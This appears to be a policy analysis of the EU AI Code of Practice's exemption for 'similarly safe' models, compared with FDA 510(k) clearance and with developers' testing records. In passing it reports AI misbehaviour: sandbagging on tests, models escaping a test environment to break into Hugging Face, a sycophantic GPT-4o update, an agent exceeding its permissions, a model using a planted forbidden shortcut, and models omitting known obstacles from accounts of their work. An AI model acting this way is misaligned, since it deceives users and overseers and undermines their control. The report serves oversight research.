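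The details are in a code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can show it is obeying the Act by following the code. Developers that don't sign have to show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

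That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*), sets out a full risk assessment that the developer must complete before release:

1. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are always on the list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people.
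2. Analyse each risk, partly by testing the model.
3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If not, add safeguards and start again.

The developer describes the results in a "Model Report" for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Normally, independent evaluators must also test the model. Appendix 2 of the chapter exempts a "similarly safe or safer model", which the developer has compared with a "safe reference model".

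### What makes a safe reference model

The reference model has the same role as the predicate in a 510(k). A developer can use a model as the reference for a given risk if it meets three requirements:

- **Assessment or age:** The model has been through the full assessment, its developer found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that went on the market before July 10, 2025 needs none of this.
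- **Visibility:** The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the developer has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training sets).
- **No known problem:** There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

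The exception for older models closely resembles what Congress did in 1976, when it let devices already on sale become the first predicates without a safety review. When the code appeared, the models on sale included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs named these models as typical of the most advanced. Any of them could therefore serve as a reference model without a full assessment under the code.

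The parallel is not exact, because leading developers had already tested these models under their own policies. But the results were not always reassuring. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that Anthropic took a precautionary approach to Claude Opus 4 because it might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk. Such a model may be acceptable only because of its safeguards. A new model with the same abilities but weaker safeguards would be more dangerous, even if both scored the same on a biology test.

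The exception will probably matter less over time. Models that were on sale before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. New flagship models tend to be much more capable than those of mid-2025, so they could not qualify as similar to them. But a developer could use an old flagship as the reference for a new, smaller model, and the appendix sets no date after which an unassessed model can no longer serve as a reference.

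### When a new model counts as similarly safe

The developer compares the new model with the reference separately for each risk. A model can therefore be similar for biological weapons and not for cyberattacks. For each risk, it must meet all three of these conditions:

- **Scenarios:** After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
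- **Scores:** The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. These are quick standard tests, but they must be at least state of the art. The developer can disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
- **Other differences:** The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, safeguards or "affordances" (such as the tools a model can use) that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. It also has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher.

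The condition on scenarios serves much the same purpose as the FDA's rule against "different questions of safety", and it leaves similar room for judgement. For example, the scenario "helping someone attack a computer network" could cover both a chatbot that explains a technique and an agent that carries it out. A developer that defines its scenarios this broadly will rarely identify a new one.

The comparison must allow for some error in the scores, because otherwise even a copy of the reference model might fail. Suppose a developer tests two equally capable models on ten benchmarks. If the new model has an even chance of scoring no higher than the reference on each, and the results are independent, it will score no higher on all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts.

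But measurement error can also hide a real increase. If each model solves about half of 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their scores is about 10 percentage points either way, assuming independent results, and with 2,000 tasks it is still about 3 points. Samwald and colleagues therefore require the developer to apply "a sufficiently wide safety margin" when it compares scores and other differences, and when it judges how well it knows the reference. They give no figure for this margin or for the "negligible" one, so a developer could treat a slightly higher score as noise, though a careful one would want the new model to score clearly below the reference.

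### Which duties the comparison removes

A similarly safe model is exempt from four duties:

- Independent evaluators do not have to test it before release.
- The developer does not have to give independent evaluators free access to it after release, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards.
- The developer does not have to send the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months, if the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified. This duty otherwise applies to a developer's most capable models.
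- The developer does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all of its models are similarly safe, it can also keep the summary of its general safety policy private.

The developer still has to identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, add any necessary safeguards and report serious incidents. Its Model Report must also explain why both the reference model and the new model qualify.

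METR's template seems to allow more than this, letting a developer run "lighter-touch evaluations" of its own on a similarly safe model, cut back monitoring after release and simplify its reports. METR warns that the template may not fully follow the code. The chapter says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which gives some support for lighter testing, but none of the four exemptions covers the developer's own evaluations.

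Another clause in the chapter uses a looser comparison. A developer need not protect a model against theft if its abilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This is partly reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model weaker than one that is already free. But the downloadable model does not have to be safe. If someone publishes a dangerous model, this part of the code no longer requires developers of weaker models to protect them against theft.

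### The code and the 510(k)

| | 510(k) clearance | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Older product | A predicate legally on the market | A safe reference model |
| Exception for old products | Types of device on sale before May 28, 1976 | Models on sale before July 10, 2025, unless there is reason to doubt their safety |
| Whose product can serve | Any company's | The developer's own, or one it could fully assess itself |
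| Scope of the comparison | The whole device, for its intended use | One systemic risk at a time |
| What must match | Intended use, and technology that raises no different questions of safety | Risk scenarios, benchmark scores and other features that affect risk |
| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which gives its reasons to the AI Office |
| What the company avoids | Direct proof of safety and effectiveness | Outside testing and some reporting, but not its own risk assessment |
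| If the older product proves unsafe | The clearance normally stands | The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the full assessment |

The visibility rule makes the code much stricter than the 510(k) about whose product a company can rely on. A device maker can cite a rival's device without seeing the rival's files, but an AI developer generally can't cite a rival's model that way. The developer should therefore know which tests the reference model passed and failed. Like the EU's rules on medical devices, this favours large companies that have assessed models of their own.

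The six-month rule has no counterpart in the 510(k) system, where a company can even cite a recalled device as a predicate. The rule gives a developer a reason to keep checking the reference model after release. An incident involving the reference model can also require the developer to update the new model's report sooner, because the two are "similar models" under the chapter.

However, the new model can stay on the market during those six months unless the developer finds its risks unacceptable, in which case the developer must restrict or withdraw it as necessary. The developer may replace the model before finishing the missing tests.

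The code's weakest point is who decides whether a model is similar. FDA staff rule on a 510(k) before the company can sell the device, whereas the AI Office only has to receive the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. It can also accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The developer has an interest in finding that its model is similar, and that finding removes the outside evaluators who might disagree.

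### Can one comparison rest on another?

The code appears to prevent long chains of comparison like those behind many 510(k)s, because a model released after July 10, 2025 cannot serve as a reference until it has completed the full assessment. If so, every new model that relies on equivalence would be compared directly with a model that had completed that assessment.

But Measure 1.2, the part of the chapter that defines the full assessment, makes this less certain. It requires the assessment before every release, with no exception for similarly safe models. The exemption from outside testing appears in the rules on how to carry out the assessment, so a developer could argue that a similarly safe model has completed the full assessment without outside testing, and then use that model as the reference for the next one.

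The wording of the six-month rule supports the stricter reading. If a developer's reference model loses its status and the developer cannot find another, it must complete all the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. This implies that a similarly safe model has not completed the full assessment, and so cannot be a reference. By its own terms, the chapter should also be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk. On balance the stricter reading seems better, but the text does not settle the matter, and the AI Office could usefully clarify it.

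Even if the code does allow chains, they should be less dangerous than in the 510(k) system, because the developer must judge whether each new model's risks are acceptable in themselves, not just whether they are close to the last model's. If the developer applies the same standard each time, this limits how much riskier the models can become along a chain. Small increases in risk could still add up, as they can with devices, and the company might release several models before anyone outside it tested one.

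Measure 1.2 also lets a developer reuse any part of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments" that is still appropriate. Under the glossary, one model can have many versions, with different tools, safeguards or extra training. A developer that describes an update as a new version of the same model can therefore reuse earlier results without meeting the conditions in Appendix 2, as long as it judges that those results still apply.

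### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer releases three products. The first is a large model, offered as a chatbot with no tools. It goes through the full assessment, and independent evaluators test it. The second is a smaller, cheaper model, also offered as a chatbot. A few months later, the developer makes the third by training the smaller model further and letting it browse the web and run its own programs.

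| | Large model | Small sibling | Updated sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack benchmark | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Biology benchmark | 72% | 61% | 61% |
| Tools | None | None | Web browser; can run programs |
| Status for cyberattacks | Reference | Similarly safe | Needs outside testing |
| Status for biological weapons | Reference | Similarly safe | Possibly similarly safe |

The smaller model is a good candidate for lighter testing. It scores well below the large model on both benchmarks, has the same uses and, we assume, has equally strong safeguards. Outside evaluators would probably learn more by testing another model instead.

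The updated sibling has almost the same scores as the earlier version, but it can try an attack on a real network instead of only describing one. A developer that looked only at the benchmarks might miss this change. For cyberattacks, the model fails two of the three conditions, because the scenario is materially different and the new tools are a known difference that could increase the risk. It probably fails them for loss of control as well, since it can now act on its own. The answer for biological weapons is less clear and depends on how much a browser would help someone plan an attack.

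Under the chapter, extra training and new tools can also be reasons to update the Model Report. If they materially change what the model can do, the developer must complete the full assessment before releasing the update. The rules therefore produce the right result if the developer accepts that the change is material. If it decides otherwise, outsiders may have no way of knowing.

### What light benchmarks can miss

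Several of the risks in the code depend on how a model tends to behave, but benchmarks mostly measure its abilities. Suppose a model takes a seriously harmful step without permission once in 5,000 tasks. A test of 500 tasks would have about a 90% chance of including no such step. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would take about 200 such steps daily. Two models with the same score on a programming test could differ greatly in how often they take such steps, because developers usually shape a model's conduct late in training, when its basic abilities are already in place.

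Rewarding low scores also creates a problem. Samwald and colleagues warn that a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call "sandbagging". In an ordinary test of dangerous abilities, sandbagging makes a model look safer than it is. Under Appendix 2, it could also exempt the model from the independent testing that might expose the sandbagging. To try to prevent this, the chapter requires evaluators to use the best available methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. This safeguard depends on how well those methods work, and relying on them in a quick benchmark is risky.

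A model's use can change without any change in its scores. A cheaper model from the same family may have far more users than the large one, or run in thousands of copies at once. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, other people can remove its safeguards. The chapter lists these as possible sources of risk, so a developer should consider them under the condition on other differences. But assessing them requires judgement, and a developer deciding shortly before release is likely to give more weight to a benchmark score.

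### Why the drafters included the exception

The drafters' main reason was to keep measures in proportion to the need for them. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission dates to December 19, 2024, says there "may be less need for more comprehensive measures" when a new model is likely to have the same abilities and tendencies as models that developers have already deployed safely. It also says that many methods of assessing risk are costly and take a lot of work.

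The number of models made this more pressing. The chairs had assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The European think tank interface estimated that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would capture about 33 models, and the chairs cited estimates of hundreds within a few years. Many of those models would be well behind the most advanced ones. Testing all of them equally would use up the time of the few qualified outside evaluators.

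In the second draft, the idea was only a principle in the preamble. The third draft, in March 2025, turned it into a measure on models derived from earlier ones. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a response from the company that runs the main platform for sharing AI models, welcomed the measure as a way to avoid duplicated work. The final version no longer requires the new model to be derived from the reference model, so two separately trained models can be compared. This broadens the exception but makes similarity harder to establish, because models with similar scores may have learned different things.

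The evidence needed for the older model also changed. The second draft referred to models that had been in use without serious harm. The final code instead requires a full assessment of the older model, but if that model was on sale before July 10, 2025, it requires neither an assessment nor a record of use without serious harm. An assessment is probably the better requirement, since a short period without visible harm is weak evidence about rare disasters, but ideally the code would require both.

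Companies wanted a wider exemption. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that outside assessment should be voluntary, and that the code should encourage it only if the model posed more risk than existing ones, the developer lacked the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors were available. The final code generally requires outside testing, even if the developer has the expertise to assess the model itself. It exempts similarly safe models, as well as developers that search properly and find no qualified evaluator.

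No public register shows which developers have relied on the exception. They must justify relying on it in a Model Report to the AI Office, but the exception also removes their duty to publish a summary of that report. By contrast, an FDA clearance comes with a public file that normally names the predicate, and researchers used these files to trace the chain of predicates behind the failed hip implant. A short public notice naming the reference model for each new model would allow similar research without revealing much about the new model.

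### Enforcement since August 2026

For its first year, the AI Office could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also demand documents and order a developer to correct a problem.

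The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

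These powers matter for the exception because the AI Office is the only body outside the company that is sure to see the developer's reasons. It could ask for the benchmark results behind a claim of similarity, or test the two models itself. How often it can do so depends on its staff. When the code was published, the chairs urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

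An incident in July 2026 showed how late the office may learn of a problem. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. If a developer were using a model like these as a reference, such an incident could be reasonable grounds to doubt its safety, but the six months would start only when someone recognised those grounds.

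### Modified models in American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this size or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any.

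SB 53 therefore needs no exemption like the EU's. A new model above the threshold needs a report however closely it resembles the last one. Updates are the difficult cases because the statute does not define a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their published safety policies how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Device makers similarly have to judge whether a change could significantly affect safety, but the FDA has written the general standard for them, while California leaves more of it to the company.

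Computing power is also an imperfect guide to which models are covered. Under SB 53, a developer must add the operations used in later training to those used to train the original model, so it cannot avoid the law by presenting an update as a small separate project. But a small model trained on a larger model's answers (a method called distillation) may take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations of its own. The small sibling in the example above could be subject to the EU's rules but not California's.

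The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Under the EU's code, a distilled model's resemblance to its parent can justify less outside testing. New York's legislature treated that resemblance as a reason to regulate the smaller model, on the assumption that it may have inherited the parent's dangerous abilities. Both approaches are reasonable, because how much scrutiny a distilled model needs depends on whether the parent was safe and whether its safeguards passed to the smaller model. The governor signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

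Congress has passed no comparable law. Three major proposals were before it in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and all of them would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to the FDA's system by requiring approval before an advanced model is released. If every update also needed fresh approval, the regulator would face hundreds of nearly identical applications and strong pressure to create a shorter route for models that resemble approved ones.

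## Do AI developers test new models less when they resemble old ones?

The leading developers run new tests for dangerous abilities on their flagship models, but they may reuse some of an older model's results for a cheaper version or a small update. Lawmakers leave most of these testing decisions to policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write for themselves.

### What triggers a full assessment

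The companies' early policies set numerical thresholds for retesting models. Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods, or every three months of further training. OpenAI's 2023 draft set the threshold at a twofold increase. From October 2024, Anthropic used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its previous interval was three months, which it found left staff too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges on its page of policy updates that one round of testing finished three days late.

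A numerical trigger can catch small changes that add up, provided the developer measures from the last fully assessed model. Suppose a rule requires a new assessment when effective compute has grown fourfold, and each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The third release would have 3.4 times the effective compute of the last assessed model and the fourth would have 5.1 times, so the fourth would trigger a new assessment. If the developer compared each release only with its immediate predecessor, no release would trigger one.

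The newer policies rely more on judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in ability | A public model significantly more capable than all those whose risks Anthropic has analysed publicly | A new frontier model for outside release, or an agent that substantially advances the frontier | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance |
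| Added computing power | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | No fixed figure |
| Elapsed time | A Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |
| New kind of product | No separate trigger | A significant change in how people can use a model, if the old reports no longer fit | Only if it brings meaningful new abilities |
| Below the trigger | Coverage in the next Risk Report, plus a system card in practice | Earlier reports can stand | The earlier assessment can stand |

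Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

Under its rule for public models, Anthropic compares each new model with those it has already analysed, including in a system card. The baseline therefore rises with every card, and a long series of small gains might never trigger a separate analysis. The Risk Reports limit this problem because they cover every public model and assess the risk that remains after safeguards, not just the change since the last model. But Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, and a model can be on sale for months before the next report.

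OpenAI's main trigger depends on which models count as "frontier". The company decides that itself, which mattered when it released GPT-4.1.

### When a rival has already released a dangerous model

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor has done, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. These conditions make the clause narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it described OpenAI as willing to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

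Anthropic adopted a similar idea in February 2026. Until then it had promised to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic can therefore justify a release partly by arguing that the model's "marginal risk" is low, meaning that it adds relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

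If Anthropic uses that argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve the report.

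Comparison with rivals can also make Anthropic more cautious. If it has strong evidence that every competitor whose models can automate AI research is containing catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protection, and to delay its own models until it can. Google DeepMind makes no such promise, but it presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones.

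A developer that compares a new model with its own earlier one is trying to show that the new model is safe. A developer that makes a marginal-risk argument accepts that the new model may be dangerous and claims only that releasing it would not make the world much more dangerous. This argument can work even if the older model is unsafe, and the more dangerous the older model is, the less risk the new one may add.

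Suppose, using invented figures, that one widely available model gives terrorists a 4% chance per year of building a biological weapon, and a second, similar model raises the chance to 4.5%. The second developer would count only half a percentage point as its contribution. Similarly, if the first developer withdrew its model, the risk would fall only to about 4%, because terrorists could still use the second. If each company cited the other's model, neither would take responsibility for most of the danger.

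The argument is still reasonable when a rival has published a model's parameters and nobody can withdraw them, but it is weaker when the rival could still fix its safeguards.

### What developers tested before eight releases

The policies leave room for judgement, so the releases are better evidence of what the companies do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a flagship model, with appendices on two cheaper related models, Sol and Luna, and an agent product called dots. Dots uses GPT-6 Astra and can work for long periods with its own cloud computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* covers an earlier agent, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the November update.

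OpenAI has two main thresholds for each danger. A model that reaches "High" could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, and one that reaches "Critical" could create new ones.

| Release | Type | New tests of dangerous abilities | What relied on an earlier product | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | New kind of product | Biology, cyber, self-improvement | Some controls from an earlier browsing agent | UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and others |
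| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Flagship | Biology, cyber, AI research, manipulation | Scores for comparison | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and others |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagship | Biology, cyber, self-improvement | Scores for comparison | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Flagship update | Cyber, among others | Biology safeguards | METR |
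| GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | Cheaper sibling | Biology (High tests only), cyber, self-improvement | Critical biology result; safeguards | None cited for these tests |
| Dots, September 2026 | New product using GPT-6 Astra | None in biology or cyber | Astra's biology and cyber ratings | Red-teamers who tried to hijack it |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Flagship update | Biology, AI research, cyber | Alignment risk, as a change from an earlier assessment | METR |
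| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Flagship update | Biology, cyber, self-improvement | Scores for comparison | SecureBio, UK AI Security Institute, Sequitur Research |

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body. Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI models, and SecureBio works on biological risks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Sequitur's test, which measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model can carry out on its own.

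GPT-6 Luna is the clearest case of a developer testing a new model less because of a comparison with an old one. OpenAI did not run its Critical biology tests on Luna because Luna had scored below an older flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the High tests, and Sol had not reached any threshold on the Critical tests.

This is better evidence than Intuitive offered for da Vinci in gynaecology, because OpenAI had directly measured the older model on the danger in question. The weak point is the assumption that a model which scores lower on one set of tests will also score lower on another. GPT-6 Sol is less capable overall than GPT-6 Astra, yet it came out slightly ahead on two of the four Critical tests:

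| Critical biology test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how well a virus shell packages DNA | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Predicting a protein's function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Predicting whether coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Predicting how viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 or less | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

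The differences in GPT-5.6 Sol's favour are tiny and may be noise. Luna would have had to exceed expectations by much more than that to reach a threshold, so leaving out these tests was probably safe. It would have been riskier if Sol had been close to a threshold.

The carried-over ratings for dots need more scrutiny. OpenAI rated dots as High in biology and Critical in cyber because GPT-6 Astra has those ratings. Critical is the highest rating, so another test could not have raised the cyber rating. In biology, though, an agent that works for longer and delegates tasks to other agents might do better than the model did in its original tests.

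OpenAI did test whether dots behaved differently from the model alone. In one exercise, staff gave it a series of related tasks with changing permissions. It exceeded its permissions in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. Testing single tasks would have missed this increase.

Anthropic usually tests its less capable models but relies partly on comparison with other models when it judges the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 notes that the model did not advance the company's frontier, since larger Claude models were more capable. Anthropic still tested the model's overall risk. It found that "alignment risk", the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, was very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A model behind the frontier can therefore still be riskier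 than its predecessors.

In July 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It added that Opus 5 had shown no new concerning properties. By the time it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. That uncertainty presumably also weakened the earlier comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5.

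According to the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the system card, Anthropic described Fable 5.2's alignment risk "as a Delta", or a change from an earlier assessment. This avoids repetition, but any error in the earlier assessment carries over.

Past experience also supports one part of the longer safety case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden faults in most situations. One is its experience with earlier models. The others concern deliberately flawed training experiments, the training of the current models and direct tests of them. One limitation Anthropic lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they did, experience with earlier models would be misleading.

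### Releases with no card or a late one

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said this was because it was "not a frontier model". A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, the company's head of safety systems said that the model did not surpass o3 in intelligence or introduce new ways of interacting with a model. This is approval by equivalence, although OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was no more capable than o3, rather than that it behaved the same way.

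That explanation is plausible for biological weapons, where a less capable model will usually be less dangerous. It has little bearing on how readily GPT-4.1 followed harmful instructions or misled its users. OpenAI may have tested for both before the release, but without a system card nobody outside the company could check. In May, OpenAI launched a public page of safety results that included GPT-4.1.

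Google gave a different reason for delaying the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it made available on March 25, 2025. It said the model was still "experimental". Google also said it had already tested the model for safety, so the dispute was mainly about disclosure rather than skipped tests. The company published a short card on April 16 and a fuller one, with results on dangerous abilities, later that month. But calling the model experimental didn't make it less capable, and people could use it for about a month before those results were published.

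A more capable version of a model can also lack its own system card. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. Companies usually justify lighter treatment of a model because it is weaker than one they have tested, but that reason doesn't apply to GPT-5.4 Pro, which is sold for harder problems.

Very small updates now often have their own documents. OpenAI published three in October 2026, according to its *Deployment safety* page: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, and a further addendum for Luna. The first two report tests of whether the updated models deceive users, obey warnings and resist attempts to bypass their safeguards.

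### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A small update can make a model behave much worse. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

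The company explained in early May what had gone wrong. It had made several changes, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful to staff on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users tend to reward agreement, so the model learned to agree with them too readily.

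OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release:

- Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with general helpfulness.
- Safety tests looked mainly for help with dangerous requests and for bad answers to people in crisis.
- Experts talked with the model to see how it felt to use.
- A small group of users tried it, and their responses were favourable.

None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results from the trial with users. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was also a poor safeguard, because people who like being flattered will rate a flattering model highly.

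Nothing suggests that the update made GPT-4o much better at building weapons or breaking into computers, so a full set of dangerous-capability tests would probably have shown little change and missed the problem. OpenAI needed an inexpensive, specific test of the model's behavior and a willingness to act on its experts' doubts.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the measurements looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes. GPT-5's system card reported tests of sycophancy that August. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had expanded its standard checks to cover users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

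### Similar scores, different behaviour

SecureBio found a more dangerous change before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The model's biological abilities were close to those of GPT-6 Astra. It scored about 61% on a practical virology test, roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Versions of the two models without biological safeguards scored 69.8% and 72.8% on a task that involves evading the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders.

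The new model's refusal rate had changed much more. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that, with OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests in the evasion task. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported the problem four days later. On November 6, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and it released the model on November 17.

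The filters would have blocked these requests for ordinary users throughout, so the finding does not mean the public would have had a dangerous model. But a user might bypass the filters, and OpenAI turns them off for some trusted customers. A developer that looked only at the ability scores would have had little reason to order the outside test that caught the fault.

The same update worsened some other behaviour. OpenAI reported that the models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work and had become easier to talk out of their safeguards, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI partly corrected the second problem. Abilities can also change quickly. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol below Critical in cyber on September 22 and GPT-6.2 Sol at Critical eight weeks later, so carrying over the old rating would have been a serious mistake.

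Behaviour can also improve while abilities stay much the same. OpenAI found GPT-6 Sol comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol in cyber ability. In one test, testers gave the models difficult hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut, called a "honeypot". GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcut in 59.6% of cases and GPT-6 Sol in none.

Rarer misconduct takes far more testing to measure. OpenAI simulated 50,319 of its staff's coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. It flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 66 times with the older model and 42 times with the newer one, a fall of 36%. If the flags are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 50.

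### Fresh tests, delays and restrictions

Much of the record suggests that developers don't approve new models just because they resemble old ones. OpenAI ran new tests on GPT-6 Astra rather than assuming that it would stay below Critical in cyber, like GPT-5.6 Sol. After those tests, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical rating. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards, and released the model on September 3 with extra monitoring for misuse and unauthorised actions.

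OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but it treated the agent as having High capability in biology and turned on the matching safeguards. In July 2025 it also delayed a model whose parameters it planned to publish so that it could run more safety tests, and it released the model in August.

In June 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. The two forms have the same abilities but pose different risks, and Anthropic does not treat them as interchangeable.

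Comparison with an older model can even lead to more testing. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, saying that a dangerous level of ability in AI research was becoming harder to rule out. It published the first of these reports, on Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

### How far developers rely on resemblance

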